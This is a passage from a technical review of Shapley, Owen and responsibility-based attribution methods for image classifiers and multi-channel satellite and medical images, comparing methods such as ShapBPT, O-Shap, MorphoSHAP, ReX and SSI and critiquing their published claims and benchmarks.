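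In the three-unit example, the first split separates a and b from c. When c is absent, a contributes 0. When c is present, a contributes 0 if b is present and 1 if b is absent, which averages to 1/2. The average of the two cases is 1/4, as before.

Every split requires two new runs of the classifier, one for each sibling, and must be repeated for every combination of outside regions in Q. For a balanced tree of depth d, the number of runs satisfies $a(d)=4a(d-1)+2$ with $a(0)=0$, so

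$$a(d)=\tfrac23\,(4^d-1).$$

Sixteen regions (d = 4) take 170 runs, plus one each for the intact picture and the baseline, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values. But 256 regions take 43,690, so splitting the whole tree evenly soon requires too many runs.

Alternatively, a method can limit the number of model runs and split only some regions. Following a single branch down to a region 1/256 the size of the picture takes 510 runs. The number of runs still roughly doubles with each level, because every extra sibling on the way down can be present or absent. When the method reaches its limit, it divides each unsplit region's score evenly among its pixels, so the map is fine in some places and coarse in others.

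Rashid and colleagues describe splitting the region with the largest total score next. Under that rule, the explanation shows strong evidence against a class in little detail, because its total is negative. A region whose halves score +0.5 and −0.5 may also stay whole, because its total is zero. Their pseudo-code instead orders regions by a weight that halves at each level, which would split the tree evenly, whatever the scores.

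### Rectangles and quadrants

The Partition Explainer in SHAP, a widely used software library, applies this kind of recursion to rectangles. Rashid and colleagues describe each split as cutting a rectangle in half across its longer side. The cuts don't depend on the picture's contents, so the first one usually splits an object near the centre, and tracing the object's outline may take many more.

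Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, propose a faster search called h-Shap. It is designed for detectors that look for one thing, such as a sick cell in a blood smear:

1. Divide the region into quadrants, with the average of the training pictures as the baseline.
2. Run the classifier on all 16 subsets and compute the four exact Shapley values.
3. Discard every quadrant that scores no more than a threshold.
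4. Repeat inside the others until they reach a chosen minimum size.
5. Give all the surviving cells equal scores that sum to 1.

The search takes at most $16k\log_4 n$ runs for k relevant cells among n. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, that is at most 128 runs per relevant pixel.

This speed depends on the multiple instance learning assumption that an image is positive if at least one part of it is positive. If a smear contains three sick cells and any one is enough for a diagnosis, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the equal scores are exact. Healthy quadrants contribute nothing, so the method can safely discard them.

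The formal condition in Teneggi and colleagues is looser. It requires the output to be 1 exactly when some subset of the pixels gives 1 by itself, which also allows an object that spans two quadrants and is detected only when all of it is visible. The first round then gives each of the two quadrants 1/2, but the next round tests each quadrant with everything outside it at the baseline. The whole object is never visible, so every score is zero and the search returns no cells. The Owen recursion avoids this because it also tests each region with its sibling present, but it requires more runs.

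### ShapBPT: merging by colour

ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the rectangles with a tree that follows the picture. It builds the tree from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance until one region covers the picture. The distance is

$$\text{dist}=(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

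where all three quantities describe the merged region, and the first factor sums the squared ranges of red, green and blue.

Suppose merging two pieces of lawn would give a region of 200 pixels with a perimeter of 60 and a range of 10 in each colour. The distance between the pieces is then 300 × 200 × 7.7, or about 460,000. Merging a dog's ear with the grass beside it would give a region of 100 pixels with a perimeter of 40 and a range of 80 in each colour, so the distance is about 12 million. The lawn pieces therefore merge first, and the ear and the grass stay separate until a higher level of the tree.

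A zebra is harder to segment because joining a white stripe to pale sand produces a smaller colour range than joining it to a black stripe. Parts of the animal may therefore merge with the background before they merge with one another.

In a test on 100 pictures with a budget of 100 runs, removing colour from the distance lowered max-IoU by 24% and removing perimeter lowered it by 4%. Rashid and colleagues kept area in every version because the tree becomes unbalanced without it.

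They then ran seven experiments, mostly comparing ShapBPT with the Partition Explainer, LIME and several gradient methods. They published the scores as plots, so the table gives only the direction of the results.

| Model | Pictures | ShapBPT compared with rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 574 from ImageNet-S50 | Slightly worse on insertion, better on deletion and IoU |
| Known-answer linear model | The same 574 | Better at every budget |
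| Swin transformer | 621 from ImageNet-S50 | Better on every measure |
| YOLO11s object detector | 274 from COCO | Better on most measures |
| Network for hair colour and glasses | 400 faces | More precise location |
| Anomaly detector | 280 hazelnuts | Clearly better at outlining defects |
| ViT-B/16 | 593 from ImageNet-S50 | Better overall |

The linear model addresses a common problem in this field, which is that nobody knows what the correct map is. If G is the object's hand-drawn outline, the model's output is

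$$v(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},$$

so each object pixel should score 1/|G| and every other pixel 0. ShapBPT needed far fewer runs than the rectangles to reach the same quality.

Rashid and colleagues overstate when they call this experiment fully unbiased, because it measures how well the regions fit objects that people outlined, and those outlines tend to follow colour edges. In a linear model, a region contributes the same amount whatever else is visible, so every region's total is exact in either tree. The only error comes from regions that contain both object and background. If 60 of a region's 100 pixels belong to the object, all 100 get 0.6/|G|. The experiment can't show how well either tree handles interactions or evidence that doesn't follow edges.

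Prabhakaran and colleagues later tested both trees on ImageNet with three networks. Each cell gives deletion AUC, then insertion AUC.

| Network | Rectangles | ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.301 / 0.869 | 0.182 / 0.802 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.244 / 0.771 | 0.215 / 0.866 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.179 / 0.741 | 0.131 / 0.733 |
| Published average | 0.280 / 0.847 | 0.175 / 0.792 |
| Plain mean of the three | 0.241 / 0.794 | 0.176 / 0.800 |

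ShapBPT does better than the tree of rectangles on deletion for all three networks, while the better tree for insertion depends on the network. For ResNet-50, both research teams found that rectangles did better on insertion. The published averages also favor rectangles on insertion, but they aren't plain means. They are consistent with giving ResNet-50 about four fifths of the weight. With equal weights, the two trees are almost level on insertion.

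Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four pictures by how helpful they were. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. Their average ranks were 1.79, 2.41, 2.56 and 3.24. In pairwise tests, ShapBPT's lead was statistically significant over the rectangles (p = 0.00008) but not over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) or LIME (p = 0.092). The participants said they liked crisp maps with little noise, but a crisp map can still misrepresent how the classifier works.

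### O-Shap: merging by model score

A colour tree is the same for every classifier. O-Shap, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose after their critique of the Shapley axioms, uses the classifier to build the tree:

1. Find edges with the Canny detector, a standard algorithm that looks for sharp changes in brightness, and thicken them until they enclose regions.
2. Run the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the picture at a mean value.
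3. Merge adjacent regions with similar scores, and repeat until one region covers the picture. This usually takes four or five levels.
4. Compute Owen values over the resulting tree.

Step 2 has a practical weakness, because a small region seldom produces a clear prediction alone. If a dog's ear, its muzzle and a patch of lawn each score 0.05 for "dog", the scores provide no basis for joining the ear to the muzzle rather than to the lawn. The outcome also depends heavily on the merging threshold, because the formal criterion minimises the total score difference across merged pairs, and that total is zero if nothing merges.

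Zhou and colleagues say their tree has a consistency property that grids and SLIC lack: if the classifier assigns a region to a class, it also assigns every larger region containing it to that class. Their proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, but nothing in a neural network ensures this. Two round patches might each score 0.6 for "wall clock" when shown alone, but look like bicycle wheels when shown together and score 0.1. The average of their separate scores is still 0.6, so the merged region would wrongly count as a clock under the proof's assumption.

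They also state that only the Owen value satisfies efficiency, linearity and their group versions of symmetry and dummy. But they leave out Owen's axiom of symmetry between groups, and without it other rules qualify. One such rule always adds the pair a and b before c, and averages only over the order of a and b. It satisfies efficiency, linearity, symmetry within groups and the ordinary dummy axiom, but gives c the full 1 and the pair nothing. Symmetry between groups excludes this rule because it requires equal totals for the pair as a whole and c, which have the same effect.

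The formula in their paper also multiplies by the binomial coefficients where it should divide by them, so anyone implementing O-Shap should use the version above.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, they report these results, where higher is better:

| Measure | SHAP without groups | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU with object outlines | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Agreement with bounding boxes | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
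| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| F1 | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| AUC | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.587 |

Apart from the mixed IoU and bounding-box results described earlier, O-Shap leads by small margins. It nearly ties with plain SHAP on the pointing game, which compares the map with the marked object.

The paper lists a perturbation measure among its metrics but leaves it out of this table, so the table offers little evidence of faithfulness. The table also omits SHAP with rectangles and SHAP with SLIC regions, which appear only in example pictures. Comparing the new tree with these two methods would show whether it helps.

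The claims about speed also need correcting. Zhou and colleagues give an example of 50 features in a tree that splits into two, then five, then five, and count 4,096 evaluations. The full tree requires evaluating 9,724 different subsets, still far fewer than the roughly 10^15 possible subsets of 50 features. They also describe SHAP's running time as growing exponentially with picture size, but when the width rose from 32 to 256 pixels, SHAP's time rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds and O-Shap's from 0.32 to 3.19. O-Shap was faster at every size, but its time grew about tenfold while SHAP's grew less than threefold. At 256 pixels, h-Shap took 0.50 seconds.

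### MorphoSHAP: nested shapes

The regions in these trees have no names, whereas MorphoSHAP uses regions that can be described in words, such as "a large elongated structure". It gets them from the Tree of Shapes, which thresholds a greyscale version of the picture at every brightness level, takes each connected bright or dark area, and fills its holes. Any two resulting shapes are either separate or nested.

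The method drops any shape that overlaps by more than 50% with one it has already chosen. It assigns each remaining shape to one of eight size classes, from under 1% of the picture to over 50%, and labels it elongated, circular, triangular, rectangular, polygonal or complex. KernelSHAP then scores the shapes using 1,024 sampled subsets and a mid-grey baseline.

MorphoSHAP treats the shapes as separate players instead of using their tree to compute Owen values. The shapes can overlap, and a pixel stays visible as long as any active shape contains it. Suppose a clock face lies inside a panel more than twice its size, and the prediction depends only on the face. Either shape alone restores the prediction, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though the part of the panel around the face contributes nothing. If the face and the rest of the panel were separate regions, their scores would be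 1 and 0.

Some pixels may belong to no shape, and MorphoSHAP leaves this background visible in every subset. Suppose a classifier gives "boat" a score of 0.5 when it sees only the water outside the shapes, and 0.9 when it sees the whole picture. The shapes' scores then add up to only 0.4. The other 0.5 isn't assigned to any region, so a reader of the explanation can miss how much the classifier relies on the background.

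Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, including Galaxy10 (galaxies), EuroSAT (satellite images), Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) and TissueMNIST (microscope images of tissue). The figures are deletion and insertion AUCs, averaged over three networks.

| Dataset | MorphoSHAP | ShapBPT | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.126 / 0.876 | 0.175 / 0.792 | 0.280 / 0.847 |
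| Galaxy10 | 0.116 / 0.876 | 0.074 / 0.811 | 0.083 / 0.843 |
| EuroSAT | 0.116 / 0.885 | 0.330 / 0.633 | 0.384 / 0.683 |
| Waterbirds | 0.257 / 0.889 | 0.292 / 0.907 | 0.280 / 0.889 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.144 / 0.820 | 0.139 / 0.452 | 0.143 / 0.552 |

MorphoSHAP appears to score best on most of these measures, but its curves are not comparable with curves drawn by area, because each step is one shape, whatever its size. Suppose there are ten shapes, and the first covers half the picture and restores the whole class probability of 0.9. If the horizontal axis counts shapes, the probability reaches 0.9 a tenth of the way along, and the insertion AUC is 0.855. If the axis counts pixels, and the probability rises steadily as the first half of the picture returns, the AUC is 0.675. Counting shapes instead of pixels also improves the deletion AUC, from 0.225 to 0.045. The ranking of the shapes is the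 same in both cases, so the entire gain comes from the scale of the horizontal axis.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also don't specify when the leftover background pixels return during insertion. They say that insertion starts from the grey reference picture, but they restore only the shapes. If the leftover pixels are visible from the start, as they are during scoring, the insertion curve can begin well above its usual starting point. Those pixels would then also remain at the end of deletion, which would count against MorphoSHAP. A fair comparison would turn every method's result into a pixel ranking, start every curve from the same picture, and measure progress by area.

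The paper's deletion figures are also inconsistent. Its tests of different settings used 100 pictures from ImageNet and 100 from EuroSAT. With the standard settings, insertion was 0.875, close to the main results, but deletion was 0.244, about twice the 0.126 and 0.116 in the table. ShapBPT's average deletion score for those two datasets is 0.253, so MorphoSHAP's lead almost disappears if the higher figure is used. Changing the baseline from grey to black worsened deletion to 0.337 and insertion to 0.786.

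The names are less reliable than the templates suggest. The pipeline found and correctly named 74% of 493 traffic signs whose shapes are known. The class summaries are also inconsistent. According to the text, ResNet-50 relied mainly on rectangles for street signs, with a share of 46.2%, but the accompanying table lists rectangles at 10% and complex shapes at 36%.

In the user study, 43 people tried to identify objects from the part of the picture that each method ranked highest. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with rectangles. The visible area matched the size of MorphoSHAP's top shape, so MorphoSHAP could show one complete shape, while the other methods' regions were cut off when they reached that size. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median response time, 6.78 seconds, but response times didn't differ significantly between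 methods.

When participants saw all the maps together, they preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6% and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. This is good evidence that people like MorphoSHAP's maps, but neither task tested whether the network used the regions in the maps.

### Refining by responsibility

Another line of work replaces Shapley and Owen values with responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define a region's responsibility as

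$$r=\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where k is the smallest number of other regions that someone must cover, without changing the predicted class, before covering this region changes it. In the three-unit example, covering c changes the output immediately, so its responsibility is 1. Covering a makes a difference only once b has gone, so a and b get 1/2 each. These scores needn't add up to the output and are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a class. But the method needs only the predicted label, which makes it usable when a system doesn't reveal probabilities.

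ReX, the newer tool from Chockler and colleagues, redefines a region's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the region, is enough on its own to produce the class and has no unnecessary members. The sets {a, c} and {b, c} both qualify, so a, b and c each get 1/2. This loses the distinction between c, which the classifier always needs, and a, which b can replace. ReX's pseudo-code still uses the earlier formula, so the definition and the algorithm give different scores for c.

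ReX works as follows:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on their combinations.
2. Compute each rectangle's responsibility, and divide the rectangles in the smallest combination that preserves the class.
3. Continue until the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
4. Repeat from 20 random starting cuts and add up the scores, with each rectangle's responsibility shared evenly among its pixels.
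5. Starting from a fully masked picture, restore pixels in order of score until the original class returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

Random cuts help when the object is in the middle of the image, because four equal quadrants might all have the same responsibility and the search would stop without narrowing down the region. If the classifier needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one visible while it divides the other, then swaps them. It can therefore handle an object split between regions, where h-Shap fails.

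Chockler and colleagues applied step 5 to the rankings from every method, so that they could compare how much of the picture each one needed. These are the ImageNet results, with insertion and deletion divided by the network's confidence in the intact picture:

| Method | ResNet-50: share needed | Insertion / deletion | ViT-B/32: share needed | Insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.110 / 0.340 | 16.9% | 0.687 / 0.202 |
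| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.006 / 0.407 | 62.8% | 0.294 / 0.254 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.987 / 0.331 | 22.5% | 0.726 / 0.167 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.647 / 0.098 | 38.7% | 0.559 / 0.092 |

An insertion AUC above 1 means the network was more confident in parts of the picture than in the whole. ReX needed the smallest share for both networks, though LIME had a better insertion AUC on the transformer. When the team placed an artificial patch over each picture, 97% of ReX's explanation for ResNet-50 lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods.

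GradientSHAP did far better than ReX on deletion. Chockler and colleagues argue that a high deletion AUC needn't mean a poor map, because a picture can contain several separate explanations. In a picture of a starfish, ReX found four regions that were each enough for the class. Removing the best one leaves three others, so the probability stays high. This is a good reason not to judge a map by deletion alone, but deletion still tests whether a map identifies the pixels necessary for the prediction. In the starfish picture, that requires a ranking that breaks all four regions early, which ReX isn't designed to find.

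The size of these minimal sets also varies between networks. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 ImageNet models. The average set covered 5% of the picture for one ConvNeXt model and about 24% for Inception V3. In all 15 models, the average set was larger for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones. A small set may mean that a network relies on a few details. It may also mean, as Kelly and colleagues suggest, that the network handles mostly masked pictures well.

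## Input channels: colours, spectral bands and scan types

Every region in the previous section includes all the channels at its location. Methods that score each colour value separately, such as integrated gradients, produce one map per channel, but plotting software usually merges these maps before displaying them.

### From three colour scores to one

Suppose one pixel scores +2 for red, 0 for green and −2 for blue, and another scores +1 for all three.

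| Rule | +2, 0, −2 | +1, +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 3 |
| Largest absolute value | 2 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | 2.8 | 1.7 |

*There and Back Again* (2020) considers sums, largest absolute values and norms as ways to reduce a vector of channel values to one number. A pixel whose positive and negative channel values cancel disappears from a map of signed sums, but it can outrank another pixel when the map uses the largest absolute value or a norm.

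The signed sum of a pixel's channel scores can correctly be zero. If a linear classifier adds twice the red value and subtracts twice the blue, the red and blue channels of a magenta pixel (1, 0, 1) score +2 and −2 against a black baseline. These sum to zero, and replacing the whole pixel with black does leave the output unchanged. But removing only the blue raises the output by 2, so the classifier does respond to the pixel, as the absolute sum indicates.

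The plotting function in Captum, a library of attribution methods, sums the channels before applying the user's choice of sign. Even with the default setting, "absolute_value", the first pixel gets zero because its scores have already cancelled. Users can avoid this by summing the absolute values themselves and passing the function a two-dimensional map. According to *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for Zennit, another attribution library, both the sum and the absolute sum are common, so a caption should state which one the map shows.

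Plain gradients can have opposite signs in two channels even when the channels' evidence agrees. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, explained a network that outlines brain lesions using two types of MRI scan, FLAIR and MPRAGE. Lesions look brighter than surrounding tissue in FLAIR and darker in MPRAGE. In correctly detected lesions, the median positive gradient for FLAIR was 0.50 and the median negative gradient for MPRAGE was −0.20. Both signs mean that a more lesion-like intensity would raise the score, but adding the two gradient maps would cancel part of this shared evidence.

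Spagnolo and colleagues kept the two maps separate and concluded that FLAIR had more influence. They could compare the sizes of the gradients because they had rescaled both scans to the same mean and spread. Without that step, changing the units of one scan would change its gradients.

### When a channel is a meaningful unit

The red channel is rarely a useful unit in an ordinary photograph. It records the red light from everything in the scene, so a white wall can have as high a red value as a tomato. The tomato looks red because its green and blue values are low. Removing the red channel also tints the whole photograph blue-green, so the result partly measures how the classifier reacts to an odd tint.

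In satellite images and medical scans, a channel often corresponds to a specific physical property. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly. Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) explain in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* that fire reduces this reflection and raises the shortwave-infrared signal because it exposes soil, charcoal and ash. A contrast-enhanced MRI scan shows where an injected agent has collected, for example in a tumour. Scores for such channels can also inform decisions such as whether to order another scan or which bands a new satellite should record.

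Even red can be informative in a satellite image, because chlorophyll absorbs red light and the red value rises when plants die.

### Separate maps for location and channel

A common summary gives one heat map for location and one list of scores for the channels. This loses any link between the two. Suppose a classifier relies only on band A in region 1 and only on band B in region 2:

| | Band A | Band B | Region total |
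|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Region 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Band total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both regions have the same total, and so do both bands. Multiplying a region's total by a band's total and dividing by the overall total of 2 gives 0.5 in all four cells, so half the credit goes to cells that the classifier ignores. Swapping the two bands would leave both sets of totals unchanged. More generally, multiplying a location score by a channel score gives every region the same mix of bands.

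Whole-channel scores are still enough for some purposes. *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) scores each band by masking it across an entire patch, to help reduce the number of bands a classifier needs. These scores can't show that a band matters for vegetation but not for water within the same patch.

### Spectral-Spatial Interpretation

Spectral-Spatial Interpretation (SSI), a method by Ma and colleagues, divides the image into a fixed grid and scores each channel in each cell. It computes Shapley values for the channels in one cell at a time, leaving the rest of the image intact.

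Let $S_g$ be the set of all C channels at position g, and let $B_g$ contain everything outside that position. The score of channel c at position g is

$$\Phi(g,c)=\frac1C\sum_{R}\frac{\Delta_{gc}(B_g\cup R)}{\binom{C-1}{|R|}}.$$

Here R runs over every subset of the other channels in $S_g$, and $\Delta_{gc}$ is the marginal contribution of channel c at position g. This is the usual Shapley formula with its weights written more compactly, except that $B_g$ is always visible. Suppose a cell has two bands, red and near-infrared, and the class score is 5 for the intact picture, 3 without the cell's near-infrared value, 4 without its red value and 1 without either. Restoring near-infrared first raises the score by 3, from 1 to 4, and restoring it after red raises the score by 2, from 3 to 5, so near-infrared gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Red gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

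The two scores sum to 4, which is exactly the fall from 5 to 1 when the whole cell is removed. Ma and colleagues prove that this always holds:

$$\sum_c\Phi(g,c)=v(N)-v(N\setminus S_g).$$

The right-hand side is the cell's occlusion score. SSI's channel totals therefore give the same heat map as covering the grid cells one at a time, which takes only 65 runs for 64 cells. SSI also divides each cell's score among its channels.

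Like occlusion, SSI misses redundant evidence: if either of two burnt cells is enough for the classifier, every band in both cells scores zero.

SSI's scores need not add up to the whole output either. Ma and colleagues give an example with two positions and one channel, in which the output is 1 if both positions are visible and 0 otherwise. Removing either position lowers the output by 1, so the scores sum to 2, although the whole output is 1. This proves that no method can always give each position a score equal to the effect of removing it and also make the scores sum to the whole output.

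The Owen value can use the same groups of channels, but it averages over different sets of visible positions.

| Classifier | SSI, each position | Owen value, each position | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both positions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

SSI scores the bands at one position while all the other positions are visible. With 64 positions, this context has only 1/64 of the weight in the Owen value. SSI is suited to measuring what the bands at one position contribute to a particular picture. The Owen value is better if the scores should be shares of the prediction.

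### Results on birds, land use and burn scars

Ma and colleagues tested SSI on three datasets. CUB-200 has colour photographs of birds, EuroSAT has 13-band satellite images of land use, and HLS Burn Scar has six-band satellite images of burnt land. When they removed part of an image, they filled it with the mean of each channel.

Their joint deletion test removes individual position-channel combinations in order of score. Their insertion test restores whole positions, ranked by the sum of their channel scores. The table gives deletion AUC, then insertion AUC. RISE here means a RISE heat map multiplied by one score per channel.

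| Method | CUB-200 | EuroSAT | HLS Burn Scar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.009 / 0.713 | 0.140 / 0.732 | 0.155 / 0.664 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.011 / 0.290 | 0.210 / 0.662 | 0.216 / 0.629 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.018 / 0.348 | 0.243 / 0.577 | 0.210 / 0.550 |
| RISE | 0.018 / 0.689 | 0.213 / 0.709 | 0.289 / 0.613 |

SSI does best throughout, and also did so with a baseline of zero. Joint deletion may favour SSI, because both the test and SSI's own scores start from the full picture. Insertion starts from the empty picture, so it doesn't give SSI this advantage. But the insertion test uses only the channel totals, so its result applies equally to plain occlusion.

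The comparison leaves out the simple alternative of removing each position-channel combination once from the full picture. On the burn scars, this would take 385 runs and would show whether SSI's averaging over channel subsets improves the ranking.

The advantage of letting the channel mix vary by location is also smaller than it looks in the table. Ma and colleagues replaced each method's scores with the closest table in which every entry is a location score times a channel score. SSI's deletion AUC rose from 0.0088 to 0.0104 on the birds, from 0.140 to 0.168 on EuroSAT and from 0.155 to 0.166 on the burn scars. This simplified SSI still beat the full tables from the other methods above. It kept about four fifths of SSI's lead over the next-best method on the burn scars, but only a third on the birds.

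KernelSHAP probably had too few samples. On EuroSAT, it scored 832 units from 3,712 runs. On a coarser grid with 208 units, its deletion AUC was 0.142, close to SSI's 0.130.

On the burn scars, Ma and colleagues also compared SSI with a sampled version of the Owen value. By their count, SSI took at most 4,480 runs and the Owen estimate up to 76,800. SSI scored better on ROAD, with 0.114 against 0.128 when the most relevant units were removed first (lower is better) and 0.657 against 0.629 when the least relevant were removed first (higher is better). They attribute the gap to SSI's fixed context and to sampling noise in the Owen estimate, so the result doesn't show that the exact Owen value would do worse.

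Sampling wasn't necessary for SSI here, because six bands have only 64 subsets, so exact scores for 64 positions take at most 4,096 runs. For EuroSAT's 13 bands, sampling saves runs, but the reported error guarantee is weak. It limits the error to about 0.007, while the contributions vary by only about 0.009.

Another test checked whether the top-ranked bands were the ones experts would expect. For burn scars, these were three of the six bands, namely red and two shortwave-infrared bands. On average, SSI's top three included 60% of the expected bands, compared with 50% for RISE and 42% for integrated gradients. A random ranking would also average 50%.

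Ma and colleagues left near-infrared off the expected list because burnt land reflects little of it. But a network may recognise a burn by that low value. Replacing the value with the channel mean would lower the burn score, and near-infrared would correctly receive a positive attribution. A faithful ranking could therefore score lower on this test.

The CUB-200 examples need similar care. Strongly coloured plumage tended to score highest in the matching colour channel, but even a classifier that weighted all three colours equally would produce this pattern, because a red belly, for example, exceeds the mean fill mainly in red.

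### Which scan a network relies on

Medical networks often receive several types of scan as channels of one image. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested whether heat maps identify the scans that matter. Their network classified brain tumours as low-grade or high-grade using four MRI types: T1, contrast-enhanced T1 (T1C), T2 and FLAIR. It classified 87.8% of test cases correctly.

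For comparison, they computed a Shapley value for each type of scan, called its modality importance. Here v is the network's accuracy on the test set with the missing scans set to zero. Four scans have only 16 subsets, so the calculation is exact. For each heat map, they then added up the positive scores in each scan, ranked the scans by these totals, and compared the ranking with the one given by modality importance, using Kendall's rank correlation. Four scans form six pairs, so the correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on all six and 0.67 if they disagree on one.

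They tested 16 methods. The table shows some of the results, together with a second test described below.

| Method | Agreement on scan order | Score on synthetic tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.02 |

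Thirteen methods had average correlations between 0.27 and 0.87, often with large variation. The other three, Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and feature permutation, gave the same map for all four scans, so there was no ranking of the scans to compare. This is unavoidable for Grad-CAM with this network, because the network's first layer mixes the scans. KernelSHAP failed only because its superpixels spanned all four scans. Giving each scan its own superpixels would fix this.

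This measure is also limited because it describes average accuracy over all patients, whereas a heat map explains one prediction. One patient's tumour may show up best in a scan that matters little on average. Setting a whole scan to zero also gives the network an input unlike its training data.

For the second test, Jin and colleagues generated tumours whose shape always matched the correct grade in T1C but only 70% of the time in FLAIR. When the two scans conflicted, a network trained on these images almost always followed T1C. They therefore gave T1C an importance of 1 and the other scans 0, and measured how much of each map fell inside the tumour, weighting each scan by its importance.

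Every method averaged below 0.5. With these weights, the measure leaves out everything a map marks in the other three scans, so a method could put most of its credit on FLAIR and still get a perfect score. The low scores therefore show that the maps located the tumour poorly within T1C, but not whether the methods credited the right scan.

Six neurosurgeons also reviewed heat maps. In one comment, a surgeon said that 90% of reading time is spent on T1C. In another, a surgeon gave a map 75 out of 100 because it marked the tumour well in FLAIR but didn't prioritise T1C. If the network relied on FLAIR, that map was faithful, and the surgeon's objection applied to the network.

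### Credit for scans that were never taken

Hospitals often lack some of the scans a model expects, so software fills in substitutes. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measures how much credit attribution methods give to these substitutes. The model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Its inputs were numbers taken from MRI and PET scans, spinal fluid, genetic and cognitive tests, and demographic records, so the study did not test attribution on raw images.

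The study used 307 people with complete data and hid every combination of MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genotype. If M is the set of missing sources, phantom attribution is their share of the total absolute credit:

$$\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|}.$$

For example, scores of 0.20 for cognition, 0.05 for MRI and −0.05 for a missing PET scan would give a phantom share of 17%.

Kamalov compared five ways of handling missing data, with other participants' data as the baseline:

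| Treatment of a missing source | Average phantom share |
|---|---|
| Mean value plus a flag marking it as missing | 12% |
| Leave the source's token out of the transformer | 13% |
| Learned placeholder | 14% |
| Mean value | 18% |
| Several values predicted from the available data | 23% |

The share rose to 28–45% when all four sources were missing. PET received the most phantom credit when only one source was missing.

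Changing the baseline to the dataset mean reduced the phantom share for mean-value filling from 18% to exactly zero, because the substitute and the baseline are then identical. The model still received an invented value, so the zero doesn't mean that the model handled the missing scan well.

Phantom credit can arise even when the scores are calculated correctly, because a substitute that differs from the baseline can change the output, and the scores have to account for that change. It is a mistake to present this credit as evidence from the patient's scan. One remedy is to leave missing scans out of the set of units and keep their substitutes in place in every subset. The observed sources then share all the credit, and the effect of the substitutes becomes part of the starting value v(∅).

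A missing scan's score also doesn't show what taking the scan would reveal. When Kamalov restored the hidden PET data, the predicted probability changed by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model had filled in the missing data.

The problem can carry over into written explanations. Kamalov had language models turn the scores into reports for doctors. Three open-weight models mentioned a missing source 48% of the time when the prompt listed only the available sources, and 88% when it also named the missing ones.

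### Correlated bands

Neighbouring spectral bands often carry almost the same information, so a network can weight them in many ways and still make nearly the same predictions. Suppose two bands always have the same value x, and a linear classifier uses $w_1x+w_2x$. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 all produce the same prediction. With x = 1 and a baseline of zero, each band's score equals its weight, so the scores differ between these classifiers, although they always add up to 2.

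In *Illusion of Explainability*, Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) twice trained a network to recognise seven crops from a season of satellite images with ten bands. Both runs used the same code and random seed, but small differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic led to different networks of almost equal accuracy. Four of the five bands with the highest Shapley values were the same in both networks. The other was a shortwave-infrared band in the first network and a red-edge band, which lies between red and near-infrared, in the second.

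They then trained new networks on only the top five or only the bottom five bands from each ranking. The table gives the mean IoU with the true crop areas:

| Bands used for retraining | First network's ranking | Second network's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| Bottom five | 0.905 | 0.898 |

All ten bands gave 0.911. Choosing by the first ranking would therefore have given the worse set, and choosing by the second would have given the better one. Both differences were statistically significant. With all 18 crop classes, the top and bottom five did not differ significantly.

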